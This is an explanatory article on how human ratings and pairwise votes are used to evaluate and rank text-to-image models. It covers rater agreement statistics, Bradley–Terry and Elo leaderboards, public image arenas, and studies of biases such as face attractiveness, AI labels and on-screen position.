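The Spearman-Brown formula, kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), estimates the correlation between the average scores of two separate groups of k raters who judge the same images. Here r is the correlation between the scores of two single raters, and Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores can serve as a rough value for it. With three raters and an alpha of 0.48, the reliability of the average score is 1.44 ÷ 1.96 = 0.73.

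| Alpha | Reliability with three raters | Raters per image for 0.8 | Raters per image for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.31 | 27 | 61 |
| 0.19 | 0.41 | 18 | 39 |
| 0.41 | 0.68 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.48 | 0.73 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.72 | 0.89 | 2 | 4 |

Three crowd workers per image were nearly enough to score alignment reliably for the COCO captions, but far too few for any single DrawBench image. A generator's overall average is more stable because it combines many images, so a ranking of generators can be right even when agreement on each image is low.

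The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, and it can be somewhat optimistic. In *GenScale*, Li and colleagues split the nine raters into two groups, and the groups' consensus scores had a correlation of 0.805. From that correlation, the formula gives a reliability of 0.89 for all nine raters, compared with 0.94 when it starts from the alpha of 0.617. Using the most common score as the consensus, instead of the average, discards some information, which may be one reason for the difference.

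A reliable average can still be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. If all raters give images with vivid colours an extra half point for fidelity, the average for those images will be half a point too high whether there are three raters or 100.

Raters can also share blind spots. For *TangPoetryBench* (2026), which tests images based on classical Chinese poems, annotators flagged 33 images as containing text from the poem. A check of every image confirmed 21 of these and found 20 more that the annotators had missed. The researchers therefore used the checked labels for text errors instead of averaging the annotators' answers. Checking works better than adding votes when someone can settle the question by looking closely.

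### Estimating each rater's accuracy from the answers

An ordinary average gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Planted test questions help identify careless raters, but researchers can also estimate accuracy without knowing any correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes the classic method, which relies on accurate raters tending to agree with one another more than careless raters, whose mistakes are scattered.

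For a question such as "Does this image contain a flaw?", the method works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer for each image as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate two rates for each rater: how often they report a flaw in flawed images, and how often they report one in clean images.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each image is flawed, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
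4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing. An image that is 70% likely to be flawed now counts as 0.7 of a flawed image and 0.3 of a clean one.

Suppose the method estimates that 30% of all images are flawed. Ana reports 50% of flaws and Ben 60%, and both raise false alarms on 10% of clean images. Chloe reports 90% of flaws and raises false alarms on 5%. For an image that only Chloe flags, the odds of a flaw are

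(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) × (0.4 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.9

The first fraction is the odds before any rater has looked at the image. Each of the other fractions compares how likely a rater's answer is if the image is flawed with how likely it is if the image is clean. Odds of 1.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 66%. The method gives the same answer as Chloe, although a majority vote would have given the opposite one.

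The method can also go badly wrong if raters miss the same flaws. Suppose that 20 of 100 images have obvious flaws, which Ana, Ben and Chloe all report, and another 20 have subtle flaws, which only Chloe reports. Nobody reports anything in the other 60. Starting from the majority vote, the method estimates that Ana and Ben are always right and that Chloe raises false alarms on 20 of the 80 images it classifies as clean, or 25%. It assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so it counts Ana and Ben's agreement as evidence of accuracy. For subtle flaws, researchers need some images that an expert has already checked.

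Later methods relax some of the assumptions. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill et al., 2009) also estimates how difficult each image is, so a mistake on a hard image lowers a rater's estimated skill less. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) models each rater as sometimes giving the correct answer and otherwise answering by habit, for example by always clicking "yes". All these methods need many answers from each rater. If a rater judges 40 images and only ten are flawed, the estimate of how many flaws they catch is based on those ten.

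Methods that weight raters by their estimated accuracy assume that each image has one true answer. This is reasonable when raters are counting the fingers on a hand. But suppose they are choosing the more attractive of two portraits, and 70% prefer photographic images while 30% prefer painterly ones. The method will treat the minority as inaccurate and give their ratings less weight, so the result may look almost unanimous even though 30% of the raters disagreed.

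### When disagreement is a matter of taste

When raters judge beauty, their disagreement may be part of what the researcher wants to know. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), pictures that divided the voters in an image competition tended to be unconventional, such as those using photographic techniques in new ways. The paper examines a widely used program that predicts how attractive people will find an image. Its developers trained it on average scores, so it could not learn which images divided opinion.

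*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) predicts each person's preferences from 70,000 personal ratings. It reports that existing methods, which aim at a general consensus, produce oversaturated and generic images. But it also found that predictions were difficult when users strongly disagreed and that near-ties between ratings added noise, so some of the variation was not a stable preference.

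Low agreement alone is not evidence of diverse taste. Raters of images from *LogoDiffuser* (2026), a method for generating logos, had a kappa of 0.013 for design quality, 0.028 for how well the logo matched the concept and 0.018 for whether the text was accurate. The paper calls low agreement "expected and even desirable" on the grounds that it reflects real diversity in perception. That argument is somewhat persuasive for design quality, but whether a logo spells "DREAM" correctly is not a matter of taste. Random clicking would also produce a kappa near zero, and a set of logos that were nearly all spelt correctly could too, because kappa is unstable when almost every answer is the same.

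Researchers can separate taste from error by showing each rater some of the images twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their answers. Suppose 100 people split evenly between two portraits. That split could come from firm preferences or from guessing. When shown the portraits again, nearly all will repeat their choice if they have firm preferences, but only about half will if they are guessing.

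Another check is to compare raters' agreement with the level that random answers would produce. *TASTE* (2026), a collection of designers' preferences among images from four generators, did this for rankings on nine criteria and found a detectable pattern in every one. For aesthetic criteria, it recommends training models on "soft preferences", which can record a 60–40 split, for example, instead of a single winner.

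Some disagreement comes from the item rather than from taste or carelessness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) studied text from 14 research papers and found that crowd workers agreed poorly with the original human coders, with an average alpha of 0.199. Yet the crowd and the coders tended to find the same texts ambiguous. An image with an unusually split vote may likewise have an unclear prompt, so the image is worth checking before blaming the raters.

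Researchers who treat disagreement as information should publish the distribution of answers alongside the average. An image that gets a 3 from all 20 raters has the same average as one that gets ten 1s and ten 5s, but a developer would want to treat the two very differently. For yes-or-no questions, a table of vote splits shows this distribution. Yu and colleagues report that their five annotators were unanimous on 238 questions, split four to one on 29 and three to two on 21.

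Three ratings per image are too few to describe a range of opinion. If 30% of people dislike an image, 25 raters can measure that share with a margin of error of about 18 points, and 100 raters reduce it to about 9. Researchers who can afford that many raters for only some images can choose those images at random. They should also give each rater an anonymous number in the published data, so that others can check whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority in the same way.

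## Turning votes into a ranking of models

A pairwise vote records only which of two images one person preferred. The best-known sources of these votes are arenas, public websites where visitors choose between the outputs of two unnamed models. The largest, Arena, listed 88 image models in November 2026, which makes 3,828 possible pairs. To rank this many models, researchers use all the votes together to estimate a score for each one.

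### The Bradley–Terry model

Most arenas use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each image model i has a score r_i, and the chance that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) ÷ [exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)]

A model's strength is exp(r). A model three times as strong as another should win three out of four votes between them. The Rapidata scores for style and coherence, which added up to 100, work the same way.

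Suppose voters compare models A, B and C, with 120 votes on each pair.

| Pair | Votes | First model's actual share | Share predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75–45 | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| B against C | 83–37 | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| A against C | 87–33 | 72.5% | 75.0% |

A computer searches for the strengths that make these votes most likely, here 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. With the best-fitting strengths, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The formula predicts that A will win 72 votes against B and 90 against C, a total of 162, which equals its actual 75 + 87 wins. The predictions for single pairs are off by 2.5 percentage points, which is well within chance for 120 votes. Strengths of 6, 4 and 2 would give the same predictions, because only the ratios matter.

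The formula can also rank models that were never compared directly. If a fourth model, D, is paired only with C and wins 80% of the votes, its strength is 4, and it should win 57% of votes against A. Raw win rates would be misleading here because a model can get a high one by being paired with weak opponents. But the prediction for D against A depends on the assumption that a single number per model captures everything voters care about.

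### What a gap in Elo points means

Arenas usually convert the scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. They multiply r by about 173.7 and add a constant, so that the chance of a win becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) ÷ 400)]

where R is a model's score in Elo points. If B's score is set at 1,000, A gets 1,070 and C gets 880.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected share of votes |
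|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Differences that sound large can therefore be modest. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the company's previous model, which means the new model would win about 61% of votes against the old one.

A model's score is meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same list. In June 2026, GPT Image 2 had 1,339 points on the *Text to Image Leaderboard* run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On a later version of the list it had 1,171, but its lead over its predecessor, GPT Image 1.5, had fallen only from 74 points to 66.

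### Why the order of votes can matter

Chess federations update Elo scores after every game. The winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number, and the change is larger when the result is a surprise:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. Suppose K is 32 and two image models start with equal ratings. If one model wins the first ten votes and the other wins the next ten, the model that won the last ten finishes about 130 points ahead. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all 20 votes at once gives a gap of zero, regardless of the order.

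Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who may have improved, but an image model usually stays the same between votes. Klassert and colleagues used Elo, the chess rating method, to rank their five portrait generators, and acknowledge that it can be unstable and favour recent results. An older FAQ from Arena, then called LMArena, also described step-by-step updates. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site now uses the Bradley–Terry model, so "Elo" on a current leaderboard often refers only to the scale.

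### Ties, margins of error and circles

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, and how an operator handles them changes the gaps between models' scores. If A wins 60 votes, B wins 20 and another 20 are ties, leaving out the ties gives A a 75% win rate and a lead of 191 points. Counting each tie as half a win for both models reduces these to 70% and 147 points. Arena software from NVIDIA offers five possible answers, worth from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.25, so a slight preference moves the scores less than a clear one. A vote of "both bad" lowers both models' scores, which the basic Bradley–Terry model can't do because it only compares models with each other.

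Every score also has a margin of error. In the example with 120 votes per pair, A's lead over B is 70 points, plus or minus 53, so its true win rate could be from 52% to 67%. Comparisons with C help narrow this range because they provide indirect evidence about A and B. Ten times as many votes would reduce the margin to about 17 points. These figures assume that all votes are independent. Artificial Analysis makes the same assumption and concedes in its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* that its intervals may be slightly too narrow as a result.

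A single ranking cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, however many votes are collected. Suppose a third of prompts ask for portraits, a third for lettering and a third for landscapes. Voters rank three models A, B, C on portraits, B, C, A on lettering, and C, A, B on landscapes. A then beats B on two thirds of prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and so predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, instead of the actual two thirds. Readers can detect this only if the operator publishes the results for each pair or separate rankings for each kind of prompt.

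### How image arenas work

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, sees an image from each of two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the names and doesn't count votes cast afterward. Visitors can vote as often as they like.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least one model in every pair to be publicly available. Arena typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing but can show new and leading ones more often. It then reweights the votes so that the extra appearances don't bias the scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed.

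Artificial Analysis began with an open arena too. In 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*, it asked visitors to choose the image that best represented the prompt, and showed them a personal ranking after 30 images. Its current method has moved much closer to a managed crowd study:

| | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone who visits | A private pool of screened evaluators |
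| Prompts | Mostly the visitors' own | Curated prompts in English, refreshed every month |
| Mix of subjects | Whatever visitors ask for | Equal weight for each use case and skill |
| Guidance | None on what to judge | Short hints about what the prompt tests |
| Checks on votes | Filters for odd voting patterns, duplicate votes and leaked names | Screening and a minimum viewing time |

Artificial Analysis generates one image per prompt with each model's default settings and displays them all at 1,024 pixels square. It randomizes which model appears on the left and which on the right. Each month it retires prompts on which higher-ranked models win no more often than chance. This avoids wasting votes on uninformative prompts, but it could also remove a prompt on which some lower-ranked models reliably beat higher-ranked ones and others reliably lose. The remaining prompts would then make the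 ranking look more consistent than it is.

GenAI Arena, an academic site, collected separate public votes on text-to-image generation, image editing and text-to-video generation. It used the votes to rank models and to test whether AI judges agreed with people.

### The leaders in late 2026

On 16 December 2025, Arena's image ranking had 3,846,390 votes on 37 models (LMArena, *Text-to-Image Arena*, 2025). The number of models has since more than doubled. The table shows the top five models for art prompts, a category with 953,510 votes, as of 29 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). It sets these beside the top five for all prompts on the Artificial Analysis list, which includes models released up to September 2026.

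| Place | Arena, art prompts | Score | Artificial Analysis, all prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1,422 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1,195 |
| 2 | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst (medium) | 1,418 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max) | 1,189 |
| 3 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 1,391 | GPT Image 2 (high) | 1,171 |
| 4 | MAI-Image-2.7 | 1,376 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1,153 |
| 5 | GPT-Image-2 (medium) | 1,375 | MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,148 |

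OpenAI's models lead both the Arena and Artificial Analysis lists, but first place on each is practically a tie. On Arena, the leader's four-point advantage means it is expected to win 50.6% of votes against the second-place model. On Artificial Analysis, the top two models are six points apart, each with a margin of error of nine points, and the site gives both a possible rank of first or second.

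The sites differ more on the size of the gaps. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 by 89 points among Arena's art voters (a win rate of about 63%) and by 47 points on Artificial Analysis (about 57%). The sites differ in settings, prompts and voters, so neither figure is the true gap.

### Arena voters compared with paid crowd workers

Arena visitors are unpaid volunteers, so they have no financial reason to rush through hundreds of votes or have a chatbot do the voting. This removes some of the worst problems of Mechanical Turk. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes across all its rankings, including those for text and video.

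Visitors who write their own prompts also know what they meant, so they can easily tell which image is closer. A paid worker who sees "a violinist on a rooftop at dawn" has to guess whether the writer wanted a photograph or a storybook picture. New prompts arrive constantly, so developers can't tune a model to a fixed test. The range of prompts is also more realistic than a researcher's list, at least for the kind of person who visits such a site.

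However, nobody outside the site can tell what kind of person votes there. A researcher using a paid panel can recruit equal numbers of young and old people, or only designers. An arena takes votes from whoever visits, probably including a disproportionate number of AI enthusiasts, and a few keen people can supply many of the votes. Arena also analysed more than 4 million prompts and found that about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic images, compared with about 10% for 3D imaging, so an overall score reflects photographic prompts much more than 3D ones.

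Private prompts make it hard to check the voters. Usually only the visitor who wrote a prompt judges the resulting pair of images, so researchers can't measure agreement between voters. They also can't easily plant a test question among prompts that visitors write themselves. Visitors get no criteria, so each one decides which qualities to judge.

Changes in Artificial Analysis's ranking give a rough idea of how much the conditions matter. In June 2026, when the ranking relied on public votes, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 and GPT Image 1.5 were tied at 1,265 points. On the later list, HiDream had 1,020 points and GPT Image 1.5 had 1,105, so HiDream's expected share of votes against GPT Image 1.5 fell from 50% to 38%. The company had probably changed its voters, prompts and instructions by then, and HiDream's early score may have been lucky because the model was new. Even so, the drop is large enough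 to matter to anyone who chose a model from the June list.

An arena is best for learning which model its visitors tend to like for their own requests, while a paid study is better for questions about particular people or a particular criterion.

### Private tests and unequal numbers of votes

Developers can test several variants of an unreleased model on Arena under codenames, get the results privately and publish only the one they choose. They can also withdraw a variant partway through its test, which nobody can do with a public model. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of the site's chatbot ranking, drew attention to selective private testing and unequal sampling.

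Picking the highest-scoring of several variants can raise a developer's score by luck alone. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, against opponents of similar strength. Each score has a typical error of about 11 points, so the highest of the ten scores will be about 17 points too high on average, an advantage that a developer who tests only one model doesn't get.

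Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of an anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes after the model's public release. The new votes correct for luck in the earlier ones, but only partly if the earlier votes still count toward the score. Developers still benefit from private testing because they can find out which variant Arena's visitors like best. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. All developers may test several variants, but those with more models to enter learn more.

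Arena's rules don't exempt image models, so the same concerns apply to them. Early scores can also mislead without any selection. GPT Image 2 joined the image ranking on 21 April 2026, and Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported a lead of more than 240 points, the largest in the ranking's history. That lead means winning 80% of votes against the runner-up. Two weeks later, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced a revised score that reflected the site's "full user base", which suggests that the first score came from a narrower group. In June, Artificial Analysis had the model only 74 points ahead of its closest rivals. When choosing a model, it is safer to wait a few weeks for its launch-week score to settle.

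Unequal sampling is easier to correct. Among the top nine models in December 2025, one had 649,795 votes and another had 5,388. Reweighting keeps such differences from favouring either model, but the score of the model with fewer votes is still less certain, with a margin of error of 8 points compared with 3 for the other. With about 120 times as many votes, the first model might be expected to have an even smaller margin, but the margin also depends on how precisely the site has measured the model's opponents.

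The operators also have commercial interests. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to companies, including developers it ranks, and reports annualised revenue of $100 million. This makes published rules and data more important, though it isn't evidence of favouritism. Arena has released its ranking software and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work. Artificial Analysis says it accepts no payment for listings or favourable results.

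### Recognisable models and careless votes

Hiding the models' names doesn't always keep them anonymous, because the images themselves can reveal which model made them. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) used 280 prompts from the Artificial Analysis arena and 19 models, and identified the source of an image correctly about 87% of the time, compared with about 5% by guessing. They could even distinguish closely related models from the same company.

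Someone who wants to promote a model could therefore recognise it and always vote for it. The effect could be significant even if such votes are rare. If models A and B are equally good and 5% of the votes between them always go to A, A will win 52.5% and appear 17 points better. That is larger than the margins of error on most of the leading models.

Naseh and colleagues suggest looking for unusual voting patterns or showing fewer images per prompt. They expect new prompts to give only limited protection, since models remain recognisable on them. Arena has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal patterns since September 2025 and duplicate image votes since January 2026. Its filter for leaked identities is less likely to help when a picture's style reveals the model. Artificial Analysis makes manipulation harder by admitting only screened evaluators, but it gives up the open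 crowd that made arenas attractive.

Careless votes, like careless ratings, usually shrink the gaps between models, and they can change the order of models that are close together. Naseh and colleagues cite a study of chatbot arenas in which a model could move by up to five places if 10% of votes were low-quality or hostile.

Some votes are uninformative because the prompt makes no sense as a request for an image. Arena found people asking the image generators for a written résumé, a video or nothing in particular. In February 2026 it introduced an AI filter that removed about 15% of prompts, after which the best models' scores rose and the weakest models' scores fell. This would be expected if the votes on those prompts were close to random. If 15% of votes were random, a true lead of 100 points would appear as about 84. Arena calls the new ranking more reliable, but the wider gaps alone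 don't prove it, since removing prompts on which weak models did relatively well would also widen them.

### What an overall score leaves out

Two models can have the same lead for different reasons. Suppose 60% of voters judge mainly by style and the rest look for mistakes. A model that wins 70% of votes from the first group and 35% from the second will win 56% overall, a lead of 42 points. A model that wins 56% from both groups has the same lead. The first model's pictures have better style but more errors than its rival's, while the second model's are slightly better in both respects.

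Developers sometimes mention coherence when they report this kind of score. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) describes the model's images as detailed and coherent. Third place in an overall vote isn't evidence that they are, though they may well be. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Visual Generation in the New Era* that evaluations often overestimate progress because they give more weight to how images look than to whether their structure makes sense.

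Category rankings recover some of the lost detail. Since February 2026, Arena has had separate rankings for seven kinds of prompt: commercial design, 3D imaging, cartoons and fantasy, photorealistic images, art, portraits and lettering. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits. FLUX.2 [dev] did well on art and lettering and poorly on portraits.

Some reversals are clearly larger than chance would explain. On 9 April 2026, Microsoft's best model led Reve's by 41 points in the Arena (2026) ranking for photorealistic prompts (1,211 to 1,170), but Reve's best model led by 35 points in the ranking for lettering (1,215 to 1,180). The margins of error were between 8 and 11 points. A company that makes posters would therefore have had good reason to choose Reve, even if Microsoft was the better choice for film stills.

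But these categories group the prompts, not the reasons people voted as they did. A model can win in the portrait category because voters prefer its anatomy or skin tones, or simply find its faces more attractive. None of the seven categories is for coherence. To rank models on coherence, an arena would have to ask voters about it and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to their answers, as Rapidata did with its paid votes.

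Artificial Analysis comes closer, because it tags every prompt with one of nine skills, including human anatomy, physics and lighting, and gives voters hints about what the prompt tests. A vote on a difficult pose with a hint about hands is more likely to reflect anatomy than an ordinary arena vote is. Voters still choose the image they prefer, though, so they may notice a sixth finger and pick that image anyway for its lighting. The narrower rankings also need more votes. The top model's 13,645 votes give it a margin of error of nine points overall. If those votes were split evenly across the nine skills, anatomy would have about 1,500 votes and a margin of error of roughly 27 points. Among the top five models, only the gaps between first and second place and between fourth and fifth are larger than that.

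## Checking what else sways the votes

A voter who sees a sixth finger but picks the image for its lighting is still judging the image. Votes can also depend on things unrelated to how well a generator works, such as a pretty face, an image's position on the left of the screen or a label saying a machine made it. To test for such an influence, a researcher varies only that influence while keeping image quality fixed, and checks whether the votes change.

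Holding image quality constant is easiest when the influence being tested lies outside the picture, because the researcher can show the same image under two labels or in two positions. To test something inside the picture, such as its colours, the researcher can edit a copy, although editing may add flaws. Sometimes the researcher can only compare different images that ought to be equally good, and the result then depends on whether they are.

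### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good image. They recruited 51 people through Prolific and kept 47 after excluding those who gave incomplete answers or withdrew consent. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

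The main test used only the real photographs, so differences between real and generated images couldn't affect it. For each set, the researchers subtracted the lower-ranked photograph's attractiveness rating from the higher-ranked one's. If a participant ranked one photograph second and rated it 70, and ranked the other fourth and rated it 45, the difference was +25. They then averaged the differences so that each person counted once.

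Under both instructions, the averages leaned clearly towards the more attractive photograph. They would have scattered around zero if attractiveness had played no part. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference. The fidelity result is more worrying, because people who favoured attractive faces when ranking by aesthetic preference were arguably doing as asked. Faces that participants found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiar faces had no significant advantage.

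To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues turned the rankings into contests between generated and real faces, giving each group an Elo score as if it were an image model. They first used the more attractive generated face and the less attractive real one from each set, then the less attractive generated face and the more attractive real one. The table shows the generated faces' average lead in Elo points over 10,000 simulated runs.

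| Instruction | Attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones | Less attractive generated faces against attractive real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | +117 | +3 |
| Aesthetic preference | +131 | −24 |
| Both groups together | +124 | −12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67% of votes. The teams' average attractiveness differed by 34 points in the first column and 10 in the second, so the columns aren't mirror images. The teams nearly tied when the difference was smaller, which suggests that matching faces for attractiveness would remove much of the distortion.

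Changing the wording helped less. Participants favoured attractive faces less when they ranked by fidelity (p = 0.028), but the generated team's lead fell only from 131 points to 117, or from about 68% of votes to 66%. The test was also one-sided, meaning it checked for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Asking about fidelity takes no extra effort and is worth doing, but most of the bias seems to remain.

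### How far to trust the face study

Forty-seven people and one collection of celebrity portraits are a narrow basis for general claims, and images without faces may not have a similar problem. The simulated rankings are also artificial, since the researchers chose the teams to differ in attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues present them as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as a measure of the distortion in any real one. The scores' standard error of 0.6 points reflects only the shuffling of the same 47 people's votes into different orders. With a new group of 47 people, the lead could easily differ from 124 by several times that amount.

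Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face highly because they had just placed it first. A separate group of raters could have supplied the attractiveness scores and ruled this out.

The hardest assumption to check is that the real photographs were equally good. None had the label "blurry" in the collection, and an automatic detector rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake than the real ones in 87 of the 100 sets, but neither check compares the real photographs with each other. Attractive celebrities may have better-lit and more carefully retouched portraits, and a flattering portrait also makes its subject look more attractive. If so, some participants who ranked the attractive face higher for fidelity were right. Using several photographs of each person, some flattering and some not, would help to separate the effect of the face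 from that of the photograph.

In the simulations, a straight line through the two overall results would put the generated team about 19 points ahead even if both teams were equally attractive. Two results are too few to rely on, but a lead like that would mean participants liked something other than attractiveness in the generated faces, perhaps smoother skin, or that the photographs weren't really the better images.

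Generators may benefit from this bias whenever voters compare generated faces with photographs. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), raters found AI-generated faces of both men and women more attractive than photographed ones. But people still correctly identified eight generated faces, chosen for their attractiveness, in 79% of judgements.

Attractiveness has a less clear effect when people judge whether a face is real. Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025), in *Too beautiful to be fake*, showed 145 people 109 real faces and told them that about half were AI-generated. Participants judged 44% of the faces fake. Men were more likely to judge a face real the more attractive they found it, while women were more likely to judge a face real if they found it either very attractive or very unattractive. Attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation. PsyPost's *People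 worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023) describes a study with the opposite result, in which people were less likely to judge attractive, symmetrical and smooth-skinned faces as human. That study mixed real and generated faces, so smooth skin may have been a useful clue. Researchers should match the real and generated faces for attractiveness, since they can't predict which way it will bias the answers.

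### Knowing that an image is AI-made

Experiments that vary only the label avoid the problem of unequal images. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed 65 people pairs of paintings, one labelled human-made and the other AI-generated. All the paintings were AI-generated, and the researchers swapped the labels between groups so that each painting appeared equally often under both. The paintings averaged 5.29 out of 7 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label. Only the label can explain the difference, although showing the two labels side by side probably made it larger.

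In a second experiment with 126 students, one group saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind. The other group looked for at least five seconds and was told to think about the painting's meaning. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 in the reflective one. The groups differed in time, mental load and instructions, so it is unclear which mattered. Still, the result suggests that giving people more time may not reduce every bias. In the face study, slower participants tended to favour attractive faces less, though that trend could be due to chance.

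When a study compares two generators, both have the same label, so its effect should largely cancel out. The label matters much more in comparisons with photographs or human art. The simplest remedy is to give raters no information about the images or, as Mannering and colleagues did, the same information about every image. Researchers who need labels can swap them between groups. Wang and colleagues also found that a neutral description of about 30 words, which suggested what a painting might mean, significantly narrowed the gap.

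Even without labels, raters form their own ideas about who made a picture. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analysed 453,865 judgements by 9,152 people and found that those who loved an AI-made picture tended to think a human had made it. Believing this may have led them to like the picture, or the other way round. The order of the questions may affect the answers, so a study mainly about appeal should ask about appeal first. Recognising AI art doesn't always make people dislike it. *Judging AI-generated paintings* cites an experiment in which people could tell unlabelled AI paintings from human ones better than chance and still preferred the AI paintings.

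### Subject, colour and polish

In the first painting experiment, whether a painting was figurative or abstract affected its rating about twice as much as the label did. Figurative paintings averaged 5.50 and abstract ones 4.66, although the same generator made both. A developer who tests a model on portraits and landscapes could therefore report a much higher score than one who tests an equally good model on abstract designs. Giving every generator the same prompts largely prevents this, but a model that turns vague prompts into popular subjects would still have an advantage.

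Strong colours and a polished finish may win votes in a similar way, though the evidence is mostly indirect. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* found oversaturation in consensus-based methods, which would make sense if voters favour saturated images. In *Position* (2025), a program trained on human preferences scored clean images above deliberately unpretty photographs by professionals, even when the prompt asked for the unpretty style. The people whose choices the program learned from may not have this bias to the same degree.

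An inexpensive way to test whether colour affects votes about coherence is to take 100 images, make a copy of each with the saturation raised by 20%, and ask voters which version has fewer mistakes in anatomy and objects. Both versions contain the same mistakes, so if the saturated copies reliably win more than half the votes, colour is affecting the answers. If voters were instead asked which image they prefer, the same result would simply reflect their taste.

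Sometimes the instructions favour polished images. The raters in *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) had to choose the more attractive and realistic image even if the other one matched the prompt slightly better. The paper took most of the wording of this instruction from a 2023 study. Votes collected this way can't show which generator follows prompts more closely, so measuring that requires new votes on a different question.

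### Position on the screen and visible votes

Random placement stops position from favouring one generator, but position may still influence raters' choices. White and Peek (2025) measured this influence in *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* with 30 Mechanical Turk reviewers. The reviewers saw a reference image from a space telescope and picked the most similar images from a group of 3, 6 or 15. They more often chose images that were close to the reference image on the page. The effect was strongest when the options looked most alike, perhaps because reviewers with no clear favourite took the nearest one. Because a computer had placed the images at random, the effect mostly added noise to the results.

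The position of the options usually has a modest effect when people are paying attention. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which concerns text, the order of two answers made a 5.1% difference to people's preferences. A badly designed page can bias the votes more. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) examined 52,043 comparisons of photographs and distorted copies, and found several people who had clicked on the left almost every time. The left button was the default, so they could finish without deciding anything. A page with no default requires people to select an answer.

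Balanced order guarantees the equal split that random placement gives only on average. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes an image-editing system, showed its own method's image first in odd-numbered comparisons and the rival's first in even-numbered ones. Showing every pair in both orders to different raters is better still, because the researcher can then measure the effect of position. If generator A wins 58% of votes on the left and 48% on the right, its balanced win rate is 53%, and being on the left adds ten points compared with being on the right. Balancing doesn't stop careless clicks from shrinking the gap between generators, though.

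Raters should not see earlier votes either. *UI-Bench* (2025) cites a 2013 experiment in which one early up-vote raised the final score of an online post by about 25%. Hiding the tally until a rater has voted prevents this effect.

### When one criterion colours another

A rater who loves an image's lighting may also give it a higher score for anatomy, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), people's overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings of every separate attribute except whether the right objects were present. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would generators that are good at most things or bad at most things.

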